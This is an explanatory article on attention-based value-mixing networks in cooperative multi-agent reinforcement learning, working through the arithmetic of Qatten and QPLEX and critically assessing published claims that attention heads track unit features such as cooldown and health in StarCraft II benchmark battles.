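# Can attention weights in multi-agent value-mixing networks be read as feature assignments?

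## Team values, mixing networks and the StarCraft test tasks

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent picks its own actions, but the team receives a single number as its reward. In one family of methods, each agent has its own estimate of how good its actions are, and during training a network called the mixer combines these into one estimate for the team. Some mixers use attention, which calculates a weight for each agent. Researchers who train combat teams in the video game StarCraft II have examined these weights and interpreted one part of the mixer as tracking the units' health and another as tracking the time until a weapon can fire again.

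### One reward for the whole team

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which Amato (2024) describes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, and each agent i observes part of that state. The agent then chooses an action a_i based on its history τ_i, which contains its observations and actions so far. The agents' actions together form the joint action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the team receives a single reward r. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

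The team reward doesn't show which agents earned it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems this causes. If each agent learns separately from the team reward, it receives "spurious" signals about its own actions, because much of the change in the reward comes from teammates it may not even observe. Having one central learner make all the decisions removes that problem but introduces the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and a second stops trying because its experiments lower the team's reward. The paper gives the example of a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. The weaker player's shots give worse results on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

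A central learner also has too many joint actions to search through. Five agents with twelve actions each, as in one of the combat tasks below, have 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions at every time step.

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing the team's result among its members. An agent's credit is the share that a given method assigns to it.

### Agent values and the team value

Value-mixing methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts using only its own history.

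The agent value Q_i(τ_i, a_i) is agent i's learned estimate of how good action a_i is, given its history. The team value Q_tot is the estimate for the joint action, and the mixer computes it from the agent values. For each stored time step, training goes like this:

1. Each agent's network outputs the agent value of the action that the agent took.
2. The mixer combines these numbers into Q_tot.
3. The algorithm forms a target, y = r + γ Q_tot′, where Q_tot′ is the team value of the best joint action at the next time step, computed with an older copy of the networks.
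4. The algorithm adjusts the mixer and the agent networks together so as to shrink (y − Q_tot)².

This procedure uses no reward specific to agent i. Amato points out that in a plain sum each Q_i is technically a utility, which does not estimate any particular expected return and can take an arbitrary value. For example, adding 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 5 from all of another's changes neither the sum nor any agent's choice of action.

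What the method does need is that agents choosing alone end up with the team's best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave this condition its name, Individual-Global-Max:

argmax over (a_1, …, a_n) of Q_tot = (argmax over a_1 of Q_1, …, argmax over a_n of Q_n)

The condition means that if every agent takes the action with its own highest agent value, the resulting joint action has the highest team value. The agents can therefore act without the mixer. Step 3 also takes little compute, because the algorithm can find the best joint action of five agents by checking 5 × 12 = 60 agent values. The condition restricts only which action has the highest value for each agent, not how large the agent values are.

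### Two simple mixers: VDN and QMIX

The value decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues adds the agent values up:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

The team value is a sum in which each agent's value has a weight of 1 in every state. Individual-Global-Max follows because maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, introduced, replaces the sum with a small neural network whose output never falls when an agent value rises:

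Q_tot = f(Q_1, …, Q_n; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

Written out for one hidden layer, with Q as the list of agent values, the mixer computes

Q_tot = W₂(s) · g(W₁(s) Q + b₁(s)) + b₂(s)

where g is a fixed increasing function. Separate networks, known as hypernetworks, take the game state s and output the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. An absolute value keeps the weights at zero or above, which guarantees the inequality; the offsets can have either sign. The state enters through the hypernetworks, and not as one more input beside the agent values, because a change in the state must be free to push the team value up or down.

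*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of QMIX, includes a payoff table that QMIX can represent exactly and VDN cannot. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. VDN adds the two agents' values, and no such sum fits these numbers. The best least-squares fit is −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. QMIX can fit them if each agent's value is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the mixer turns totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. In a two-step version of the game, one agent first chooses between this table and another that always pays 7. VDN estimated the payoff of 8 at about 6.5, so it led the agents to the table that pays 7, while the agents trained with QMIX earned 8.

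QMIX also cannot represent some payoff tables. If the payoff for both agents choosing A changes from 0 to 2, each agent's better action depends on what the other does, so no non-decreasing mixer can reproduce the table. QMIX still finds the best joint action in it. More generally, Son and colleagues state that adding the values or mixing them monotonically is sufficient for Individual-Global-Max but not necessary.

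Researchers still build on both mixers. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) proves that the VDN, QMIX and QTRAN conditions each guarantee Individual-Global-Max across a whole set of environment models.

VDN is too simple to reveal much about how a mixer treats a particular agent, and QMIX is hard to interpret because each agent's value passes through many state-dependent weights and a non-linear function. In *Qatten*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020) criticised QMIX for leaving the mixing a black box and built a mixer from attention instead.

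### Attention

Attention takes a weighted average, using weights that the network computes afresh for each input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the standard form for machine translation. Each item i in a list has a key k_i and a value v_i, and a query q represents what the network is currently working on. Both q and k_i are lists of d numbers, produced by learned transformations. The score of item i is z_i = q · k_i / √d, which is large when query and key point the same way. The softmax function turns scores into weights, λ_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the output is Σ_i λ_i v_i. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so one item's weight can rise only if others fall, and adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. A head is one such calculation with its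 own learned transformations, and a network usually runs several heads in parallel. In Qatten the items are the agents, the query comes from the game state, the keys come from the units' features, and the agent values take the place of the v_i. The attention weight λ_i,h is the weight that head h gives to agent i. Vaswani and colleagues were already interpreting heads in the 2017 paper, where they remarked that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

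### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Most of the evidence about attention in mixers comes from one benchmark, SMAC, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). It consists of 14 short battles, called maps, between two small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. The team wins if it kills every enemy unit before time runs out.

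An agent observes only what is within 9 units and can attack only within 6. It cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move north, south, east or west, attack a specific enemy, stop, or, once dead, do nothing. With six enemies, that makes twelve actions.

In the version of the default reward that Rashid and colleagues describe, the team receives the damage it deals at each time step, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing the whole enemy army, all scaled so that an episode can yield at most 20. Protecting a teammate earns nothing directly. On a map called MMM2, Yang and colleagues describe the winning tactic as sending the Medivac, a healing unit that cannot attack, ahead of the others to absorb enemy fire and then pulling it back to heal. The Medivac therefore adds to the reward only by helping its teammates survive to deal damage and make kills.

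For each allied unit i, the mixer in Qatten receives a short list of numbers called the unit features, u_i. SMAC divides each number by its maximum.

| Unit feature | Meaning | 5m_vs_6m | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates relative to the centre of the map | yes | yes |
| Health | Damage the unit can still take before it dies | yes | yes |
| Cooldown | Minimum delay before the next attack; high just after the unit has fired | yes | yes |
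| Shield | Extra protection that attackers must remove before health falls; it can grow back if no new damage arrives | no | yes |
| Type | Which kind of unit it is | no | yes |

Samvelyan and colleagues list cooldown in the full state, which is available only in training, and not among the features that agents observe. The wait between shots also varies at random, as Rashid and colleagues note in their 2020 account, so an agent that remembers its last attack can estimate its cooldown but cannot know it exactly. A mixer that uses cooldown is therefore using information that the agents lack.

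Yang and colleagues published attention weights for the maps in the table's last two columns. In 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six. The allied units are all the same type and have no shields, so they can differ only in position, health and cooldown. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots fight at close range and are especially effective against Stalkers. On a related map, Rashid and colleagues saw QMIX teams learn to block the enemy with their Zealots while the Stalkers fired from behind. A unit's type therefore correlates with its position, and probably with how soon it is hurt and how often it fires.

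The maps also differ in difficulty. SMAC's designers class 5m_vs_6m as hard and 3s5z_vs_3s6z as super hard. In the runs of Yang and colleagues, VDN and QMIX each won a median of 63% of test battles on 5m_vs_6m, but on 3s5z_vs_3s6z the medians were 0% for VDN and 1% for QMIX.

SMAC has since lost most of its value as a measure of progress. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor with randomly generated battles, reports that algorithms had reached near-perfect scores on the original. It also reports that policies trained with only the current time step as input still won a non-trivial share of battles on many maps. Battles on a fixed map are evidently similar enough that a policy can sometimes win without observing them.

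### Three meanings of "head 1 tracks cooldown"

For 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Yang and colleagues report that the head they number 1 "focuses on the output damage", on the ground that units with a high cooldown, which have just fired, receive high weights from it. A reader might shorten this to "head 1 tracks cooldown". The shorter sentence can make any of three claims:

1. Over many time steps, the attention weight λ_i,1 correlates with the cooldown of unit i.
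2. Head 1 computes its score for unit i from that unit's cooldown: change the cooldown in the mixer's input, leave every other number alone, and the score changes.
3. The team value depends on cooldown through head 1: the same change, acting only by way of that head's weights, alters Q_tot.

A correlation between a head's attention weights and a feature does not show that the head uses that feature. If head 1 scores units by type alone and gives Stalkers higher scores, and Stalkers do most of the firing early in the battle, the weights will correlate with cooldown even though cooldown plays no part in the score. A head can also use cooldown without its weights showing a correlation, if other features affect the score much more.

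Cooldown can affect the team value through the head's weights only if the head uses cooldown in its scores, because the weights cannot change unless the scores do. But using cooldown in the scores does not guarantee an effect. If all eight agents have an agent value of 2 at some time step, head 1's weighted average is 2 however it distributes its weights, so even weights that follow cooldown perfectly make no difference to Q_tot at that step.

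## How an attention mixer turns unit features into weights

Whether a head uses cooldown in its scores depends on the arithmetic inside the mixer, which in Qatten is short enough to write out in full. A reader with the trained network can calculate exactly how a head compares two units in a given state.

### From unit features to the team value

The mixer receives the agent values of the actions that the agents took, the unit features u_1, …, u_n, and the full game state s, of which the unit features are a part. Yang and colleagues use four heads. Each head h goes through these steps:

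1. A two-layer network turns the state into the query q_h(s), a list of 32 numbers. The first layer has 64 outputs, and a function called ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero.
2. A single layer turns each unit's features into a key, also of 32 numbers: K_h u_i + d_h. Here K_h is a matrix of learned weights and d_h is a list of learned offsets. Yang and colleagues list no activation function, such as ReLU, for this layer.
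3. The product of query and key gives the unit's score: z_i,h = q_h(s) · (K_h u_i + d_h) / √32.
4. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights over the agents: λ_i,h = exp(z_i,h) / Σ_j exp(z_j,h).
5. The head outputs the weighted average of the agent values, Σ_i λ_i,h Q_i.

The mixer then adds the outputs of the four heads to a term that depends only on the state:

Q_tot = c(s) + Σ_h Σ_i λ_i,h Q_i

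A network with 32 hidden units computes c(s), which lets the team value rise when the battle is going well even if no agent's value changes.

Grouping the terms by agent gives Q_tot = c(s) + Σ_i k_i Q_i, where k_i = Σ_h λ_i,h is the total weight of agent i. Within one state, Qatten is therefore VDN with unequal weights. Raising Q_i by 1 raises Q_tot by k_i, whatever the other agents' values are. The weights are positive and do not depend on the actions, so Individual-Global-Max holds. The total weight also affects learning, because the gradient of the loss (y − Q_tot)² with respect to Q_i is proportional to k_i.

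All units share the same K_h and d_h, so a unit's index in the list doesn't affect its key, and two units with identical features always get identical weights. On 5m_vs_6m, each unit's four features are its two coordinates, health and cooldown. K_h therefore has 32 rows and 4 columns, and any difference between two Marines' weights comes from those four numbers.

In this basic version the total weights of the agents always sum to 4, one for each head. Each head's output also lies between the smallest and the largest agent value, so the four heads together can contribute no more than four times the largest. Yang and colleagues relax this limit in another version, which multiplies each head by a head weight w_h(s):

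Q_tot = c(s) + Σ_h w_h(s) Σ_i λ_i,h Q_i

A two-layer network, with 64 outputs in the first layer and 4 in the second, computes the head weights from the state, and an absolute value makes them non-negative. Each total weight becomes k_i = Σ_h w_h λ_i,h. These total weights now sum to Σ_h w_h, which can change from one state to the next.

| Part of the mixer | Input | Layer sizes | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
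| Query, one per head | state | 64 (ReLU), 32 | none |
| Key, one per head | features of one unit | 32 | none |
| Head weights | state | 64 (ReLU), 4 | absolute value |
| State term c(s) | state | 32 (ReLU), 1 | none |

### A forward pass with three agents

Suppose a mixer has two heads and three agents, with each agent described by health, cooldown and a type code of 0 or 1. In the current state, head 1 scores each agent by its cooldown, head 2 scores each agent by twice its health, and neither head uses type.

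| Agent | Health | Cooldown | Type | Score, head 1 | Weight, head 1 | Score, head 2 | Weight, head 2 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

For head 1, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 4.72, so agent 2's weight is 2.72 / 4.72 = 0.58. Agents 1 and 3 differ only in type, so they get the same weights throughout.

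Let the agent values be 4, 2 and 1, and let c(s) be 0.5. Head 1 outputs 0.21 × 4 + 0.58 × 2 + 0.21 × 1, which is 2.21 when calculated with the unrounded weights, and head 2 outputs 2.41. The team value is 0.5 + 2.21 + 2.41 = 5.12. Multiplying each agent's value by its total weight across both heads, then adding the products and c(s), gives the same answer.

If head 1 is given a head weight of 0.5 and head 2 a head weight of 3, the attention weights stay the same, but the total weights become 1.33, 0.84 and 1.33, and the team value rises to 8.83. Agent 2 goes from having the largest total weight to having the smallest, and a map of attention weights would not show this change.

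The softmax also makes each agent's weight depend on the other agents' features. Before agent 2 took damage, all three units had a health of 0.9, and each had a weight of 0.33 in head 2. The hit on agent 2 raised the weights of agents 1 and 3 to 0.41, although neither of those units had changed. In a plot of attention weights over a battle, one agent's line can therefore rise because of a change in another agent.

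### Reading feature coefficients off the network

The key layer has no activation function, and this makes an exact reading possible. Multiplying out the score gives

z_i,h = β_h(s) · u_i + (a term that is the same for every unit), with β_h(s) = K_hᵀ q_h(s) / √32

where K_hᵀ is K_h with its rows and columns exchanged. The common term comes from the offsets d_h, and it cancels in the softmax. What remains is a list with one number per unit feature, the feature coefficients of head h in state s. For any two agents i and j,

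log(λ_i,h / λ_j,h) = β_h(s) · (u_i − u_j)

In the example, head 2 has a coefficient of 2 on health and 0 on everything else. Agents 1 and 2 differ in health by 0.4, so the logarithm of the ratio of their weights should be 0.8, and log(0.408 / 0.183) is 0.8. This ratio also avoids the problem of the rising line, because it depends only on the coefficients and the features of i and j. If the coefficients stay fixed, a change in a third unit does not affect it.

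Computing β_h(s) takes one pass of the state through the query network and one multiplication by K_h, with no statistical estimation. On 5m_vs_6m, this gives four numbers for each head and state. SMAC divides each feature by its maximum, so a cooldown coefficient of 1 means that a unit at full cooldown, which has just fired, gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of an otherwise identical unit that is ready to fire. Omitting the division by √32 would change how the network scales its keys and queries but not the form of the result.

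The attention weights alone are a much poorer guide to the coefficients. In the example, agent 2 is the only unit with a cooldown and the only one that has lost health. A head with a coefficient of −2.5 on health and 0 on cooldown would give the same score differences between the three agents as head 1, and therefore the same weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Nobody could tell from the weights at that one time step whether the head favours units that have just fired or wounded units. With the trained network, a reader can tell which it is, because K_h and q_h(s) give a coefficient on either cooldown or health.

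A coefficient's effect in a given state depends on both its size and how much the feature varies between units, so a large coefficient can have little effect. If a head has a coefficient of 3 on a horizontal coordinate but all the units stand within 0.05 of one another, position changes the ratio of two weights by at most 16%. A health coefficient of 1 has a larger effect in the same state if one unit is at full health and another is nearly dead. Where the features mark a unit's type with one 0-or-1 number per type, type affects the ratio of two living units' weights only through the difference between their types' coefficients, so neither coefficient means much without the other.

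The coefficients β_h(s) also depend on the state s. The query network can give head 1 a positive cooldown coefficient at the start of a battle and a negative one near the end. The head tracks cooldown in general only if the coefficient keeps its sign across the states that occur in play and cooldown accounts for much of the difference between the units' scores in those states.

Unit features are also part of the game state, so cooldown enters the mixer through both the unit's key and the query. Raising agent 2's cooldown only in the key input changes the ratios of weights as β_h(s) predicts. Raising it in the full state may also change β_h(s), and with it the weights of all the units. A head with a cooldown coefficient of exactly zero could therefore still respond to cooldown, for example by putting more weight on healthy units whenever most of the team has just fired. The feature coefficients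 show how a head compares units in a given state, but not why the query network produced those coefficients.

Some attention mixers don't allow this reading. *Graph Convolutional Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Naderializadeh, Hung and colleagues, 2020) describes a mixer called GraphMIX that treats the team as a graph. It has a weight for each ordered pair of agents, and computes both query and key from the memory of the agents' own networks, which summarises what each agent has seen and done. The logarithm of a ratio of two weights is still a difference in scores, but the coefficients would apply to learned memory values that have no names. The agent values then pass through another network that uses these weights and can have non-linear layers, so a pair's weight is not a multiplier on any agent's value.

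### Weights on dead units

In SMAC, when a unit dies, all of its features in the state become zero. Its key is then just the offset d_h, which is also part of every other key. Apart from the term that d_h adds to every score, the dead unit's score is 0. Because exp(0) = 1, the softmax gives the dead unit a positive weight, as it does every other unit.

Yang and colleagues' formula normalises over all agents, including dead ones. Suppose one Marine out of five survives with a score of 1, and the four dead Marines each score 0. The survivor's weight is 2.72 / (2.72 + 4) = 0.40, and the dead Marines share the other 0.60. If the mixer instead masks dead units (leaves them out of the softmax), the survivor gets a weight of 1.

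The sign of a head's coefficients affects how much weight dead units receive. A head with a health coefficient of −2, which one might describe as attending to wounded units, gives a lone survivor with a health of 0.9 a score of −1.8. The survivor's weight is then 0.04, and each of the dead Marines gets 0.24. Coordinates are relative to the centre of the map, so a dead unit has the same position features as a living one standing exactly in the centre.

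Agent deaths are too common to treat as an exception. On most SMAC maps, an agent is dead in about 20% of the time steps in a training batch, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), which studies a different family of training methods. With five agents, that averages one dead agent per time step. The paper's value network performed better when a dead agent's input was all zeros except for the agent's number than when it still described the rest of the battle.

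A dead agent's weight does little harm to the team value. The agent's only available action is to do nothing, so its term k_i Q_i does not depend on any choice and acts much like an addition to c(s). The weight can distort an interpretation much more. Suppose a head uses only type, with a coefficient of 1 on being a Zealot. Death sets the type features to zero too, so a living Zealot gets 2.7 times the weight of a dead one. Over a whole battle, the head's weights on Zealots would correlate with their health, even though its health coefficient is zero.

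Copies of a mixer's code can differ in whether they mask dead units, and some may add an activation function to the key layer, so it is worth checking the particular network behind an attention map. Two short tests do this:

- Run the mixer on a state from late in a battle. A masked unit has a weight of zero, whereas an ordinary softmax gives every unit a positive weight, even if it is small.
- Raise one living unit's cooldown by 0.1 in the key input, with the query held fixed, and then by 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio between its weight and another unit's should move twice as far for the larger change. If it does not, the key layer is non-linear and a single list of coefficients cannot describe the head in that state.

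### The theorem and the network

Yang and colleagues justify the form of the mixer with a theorem about team values in general. It says that near the best joint action, any team value that is a smooth function of the agent values is approximately a weighted sum of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Write Q_tot as a power series in the agent values. It has a constant, terms in single values Q_i, terms in products Q_i Q_j of two values, and so on. A term of order h has h factors.
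2. Consider a small change in one agent's action, starting from the best joint action. Because Q_tot is at a maximum, its slope there is zero. If Q_tot really does depend on Q_i, the slope of Q_i must be zero as well. So Q_i = α_i + δ_i, where α_i is the agent's value at the best joint action and δ_i is proportional to the square of the change in action.
3. Substitute this into the power series. Any product of two or more δs is small enough to ignore. What is left is a constant plus a multiple of each δ_i, and since δ_i = Q_i − α_i, that is a weighted sum of the agent values.

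Collecting the terms by order gives

Q_tot ≈ c(s) + Σ_i λ_i(s) Q_i, with λ_i(s) = Σ_h λ_i,h(s)

where λ_i,h now stands for the part of agent i's weight that comes from the terms of order h. For h = 1 this part is the derivative of Q_tot with respect to Q_i. For h = 2 it is the sum over all agents j of the second derivative with respect to Q_i and Q_j, times α_j. In general it combines the derivatives of order h with products of h − 1 of the α values, divided by (h − 1)!. All these derivatives are taken at agent values of zero.

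Suppose two units tend to shoot at the same target, so each adds less when the other is doing well. We can model this as Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 − 0.25 Q_1 Q_2, with α_1 = 2 and α_2 = 1. The order-1 weights are both 1, and the order-2 weights are −0.25 for agent 1 and −0.5 for agent 2. Each agent's weights add up to the slope of the team value at the best joint action, which is 0.75 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2, in agreement with the theorem.

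Qatten assigns one head to each order, up to four, but the network does not support reading the theorem's meaning into the trained heads. A softmax weight cannot be negative, so no head can reproduce −0.25 and −0.5. Each head's weights also sum to 1, a condition the theorem does not place on any order. In the version without head weights, head 4 therefore has the same total weight as head 1, although the high orders shrink in the theorem. Head weights can make one head smaller than another, but they are also non-negative, and nothing requires the higher-order heads to be the smaller ones.

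The numbering of the heads is arbitrary. All four have the same structure and receive the same inputs, so swapping the learned parameters of heads 1 and 4, along with the matching outputs for the head weights, would leave Q_tot unchanged in every state. Training minimises the error in Q_tot, which is the same for both arrangements. Head 1 in one training run therefore has no particular connection to head 1 in another.

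The theorem concerns derivatives of the team value with respect to agent values and does not involve unit features such as health, cooldown or type. Computing the weights from unit features is a choice in the network's design, and any link between a particular head and a particular feature has to come from training.

The claim that the terms shrink "super-exponentially" with h may not hold with only four heads. The factorial eventually makes the terms shrink, provided that the derivatives do not grow too fast, but the powers of α can make them grow at first. If the derivatives are all of similar size and the α values are around 5, the factors 5^(h−1) / (h−1)! for the first four orders are 1, 5, 12.5 and 20.8, and they start to fall only after order 6. Values of this size are plausible, since an episode in SMAC can yield a reward of up to 20. But agent values have no fixed scale, so the split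 between orders depends partly on the units in which the network expresses them.

The restriction to small changes near the best joint action is more serious. Agents in SMAC choose from a list, such as moving north or attacking enemy 3, and there may be no joint action close enough to the best one for the approximation to hold. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) tested several mixers on a payoff table that makes this problem severe. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 8 if both choose the first, −12 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. The table has a single state, so Qatten's weights are constants and the mixer can only add up one number per agent and action. It estimated the best joint action at −6.2 and the −12 outcomes at −4.9. VDN gave the same estimates, which match the least-squares additive fit. That fit also puts the 0 outcomes at about −3.6,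 so both mixers ranked the best joint action last.

Attention gives Qatten weights that change with the state, which VDN lacks. But it does not let the mixer represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what a teammate does at the same time. Wang and colleagues therefore describe Qatten as a variant of VDN with global information added.

### QPLEX: weights that depend on actions

Wang and colleagues' mixer, QPLEX, also has attention heads and produces a weight for each agent. Its weights serve a different purpose from Qatten's, so a reader who reads a QPLEX attention map like one from Qatten will misinterpret it.

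QPLEX first rescales each agent value, using a positive factor r_i and an offset b_i that depend on the state or on the agents' joint history. It then splits the result into two parts. V_i is the value of the agent's best action, and the advantage A_i is the value of the action that the agent took minus V_i. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for a worse one. The team value is

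Q_tot = Σ_i V_i + Σ_i λ_i A_i

and the weight of each agent is a sum over heads,

λ_i = Σ_h λ_i,h(s, a) φ_i,h(s) v_h(s)

where a is the joint action and v_h is a positive multiplier for the whole head, similar to a head weight. Both λ_i,h and φ_i,h come from a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On StarCraft, Wang and colleagues use four heads and a single layer for each of these parts.

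A sigmoid computes each agent's weight separately, so a rise in one agent's weight does not force another's down, and all the weights of a head can be close to 1 or close to 0 at once. The logarithm of a ratio of two weights loses its simple meaning, but with only one layer before the sigmoid, log(λ_i,h / (1 − λ_i,h)) is a linear function of the inputs. Those inputs are the whole state and the joint action, which are the same for every agent, so each agent needs its own set of coefficients. With five agents, a head has 25 coefficients for allied cooldown, one for the effect of each unit's cooldown on each agent's weight, so the claim that a head tracks cooldown is no longer about a single number.

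Because the weights depend on the joint action, a state also has no single attention map. On 5m_vs_6m, each of the 248,832 joint actions could have different weights. This dependence widens the range of team values QPLEX can represent. Wang and colleagues prove that, with large enough networks, QPLEX can represent every team value that satisfies Individual-Global-Max. On the payoff table above, it estimated the value of the best joint action as 8.0 and the −12 outcomes as between −12.1 and −12.2.

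The most important difference for interpretation is that the weights multiply advantages. Suppose an agent's best action is worth 5 and it takes one worth 3, so its advantage is −2. With a weight of 0.5 the agent contributes 5 − 1 = 4 to the team value, and with a weight of 2 it contributes 5 − 4 = 1. If it takes its best action, it contributes 5 whatever the weight is. In test battles every agent takes its best action, so every advantage is zero. An attention map recorded in such a battle therefore shows weights that have no effect on Q_tot for the actions taken. The weights do matter for the worse actions the agents might have chosen. They also matter in training, where some actions are random and stored battles contain actions that the current agent values no longer rank first.

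The weights λ_i do not divide the training correction between the agents either. Wang and colleagues stop the error signal from passing back through A_i to make training more stable, so the correction to agent i's value is proportional to the rescaling factor r_i. The weight λ_i affects this correction only through the size of the overall error, which is the same for the whole team. The closest counterpart in QPLEX to Qatten's total weight k_i is r_i, because it multiplies the agent value even when every agent takes its best action. On StarCraft, a single layer with an absolute value computes r_i without attention.

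## What published attention maps report

The published evidence for Qatten consists of two heat maps, one of a battle on 5m_vs_6m and one of a battle on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and a few paragraphs of commentary. In each heat map, the rows are time steps, the columns are agents grouped by head, and the colour of a cell shows an attention weight λ_i,h. Yang and colleagues gave no feature coefficients for either battle.

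### Near-equal weights on 5m_vs_6m

On 5m_vs_6m, the five Marines have similar weights. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Marines' similar roles. They suggest this may also explain why VDN, which weights agents equally, slightly outperforms QMIX there. In their table of median win rates, however, VDN and QMIX tie at 63%, below Qatten's 74%.

A simpler explanation for the similar weights at the start of the battle is that all five Marines have full health and no cooldown, so only position can separate their weights. If they stand close together, each gets about 0.2 regardless of what the network has learned about roles. Near-equal weights are more informative once some Marines have taken damage or fired, because they then imply that the head's coefficients on health and cooldown are small or offset each other. But "similar" here describes colours on a heat map, so the exact size of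 the differences is unknown.

The earlier paper *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses attention in a critic, a network that estimates values to train the agents' policies. It plots the entropy of each head's weights, −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i, during training, next to the maximum that equal weights would give. In one task, the agents came to use different combinations of the four heads, while in another, where they shared their rewards, they all used the heads similarly.

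With five agents, the maximum entropy is log 5, or 1.61, and a head that puts all its weight on one agent has an entropy of 0. Entropy changes little near its maximum, so weights of 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16 still have an entropy of 1.60, although the largest is 1.5 times the smallest. Entropy also doesn't show which feature separates the agents.

The weights are clearly unequal only late in the battle, when agent 0 is the only Marine alive and has the highest weight. Yang and colleagues write that this encourages agents to survive. The high weight doesn't identify a particular feature, whether or not dead units are masked. With masking, the last survivor's weight is always 1. Without masking, the survivor has the highest weight in any head that scores it above a dead unit, which could be because of its health, cooldown or position.

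The remark about survival is a claim about training, because positive weights do not change which action an agent prefers. Any encouragement to survive would have to come from what the agent learns. Testing this would require comparing how long agents survive with and without the learned weights, and Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Cooldown, type and health on 3s5z_vs_3s6z

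The weights differ more from each other on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and the commentary is more specific. Yang and colleagues number the heads from 0, so head 1 is the second of four.

| Head | What Yang and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| 0 | Attends to agent 6, a Zealot with high health |
| 1 | Gives high weights to units with high cooldown; favours Stalkers, with almost no weight on the other type at the beginning; attends to agent 1, a Stalker with high health |
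| 2 | Favours Stalkers in the same way; attends to agent 1 |
| 3 | Attends to agent 6 |

The original text mislabels some of the agents. It identifies agents 0, 1 and 2 as Stalkers, then says that "Stalkers (Agent 3-7)" receive almost no attention at the beginning. The team has only three Stalkers, so agents 3 to 7 must be Zealots, and the next sentence calls agent 6 a Zealot. The paper's table of game maps also lists "Medivac absorbs fire" as the challenge of 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where neither side has a Medivac.

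Head 1 is linked to cooldown, type and health. These features are hard to tell apart in one battle because the first units to fire are likely to be Stalkers.

Suppose head 1 depends only on unit type, with a coefficient of 3 on being a Stalker and 0 on everything else. At the start, each Stalker gets a weight of 0.31 and each Zealot 0.015, which fits "almost no attention". If two of the Stalkers die, their type features become zero and, without masking, the weight on agent 1, the surviving Stalker, rises to 0.74. An observer would see a high weight on a healthy Stalker, and high weights on units that had just fired, as long as those units were Stalkers.

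This explanation would be weaker if head 1 had given a high weight to a Zealot that had just attacked and lower weights to Stalkers that were ready to fire. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the high-cooldown units included any Zealots. The health readings have the same weakness. They are based on one Stalker and one Zealot, and the heads divide between the two by type, so a type preference in each head could produce both readings.

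Yang and colleagues write that they analyzed "the correlation of attention weights and agent features", but they report no correlation coefficient and do not say how many battles they analyzed. They trained with five seeds and averaged the win rates, but do not say whether a cooldown head appeared in more than one of the five networks. They also give no baseline, such as the same plot from an untrained mixer. Four heads and six features (two coordinates, health, cooldown, shield and type) make 24 possible pairings, so a reader searching one heat map by eye could easily find a few that seem to match.

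The evidence is weakened further by Qatten's low win rate on this map, about 16% of test battles after 2 million training steps. That beat every method it was compared with, but the pattern of weights might well change with more training. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the plotted battle was a win. They also used the version with head weights on this map but plotted only λ_i,h, so a head with a head weight near zero would look as important as the rest.

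Yang and colleagues explain one result by attention without showing any weights. On the map bane_vs_bane, each side has 20 Zerglings and four Banelings, which are vital to winning. Qatten won 97% of battles and QMIX won 62%, a gap they attribute to Qatten concentrating on the four Banelings. Their own results make this explanation doubtful. VDN, which weights all 24 agents equally, won 90%, and agents that learned separately with no mixer won 97%, so a high win rate on this map doesn't show that the weights favour Banelings.

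### Two readings of 2s3z

Two other papers interpret attention on 2s3z, an easy map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. Both report that Zealots attend to other Zealots, though this attention does not combine agent values in either paper.

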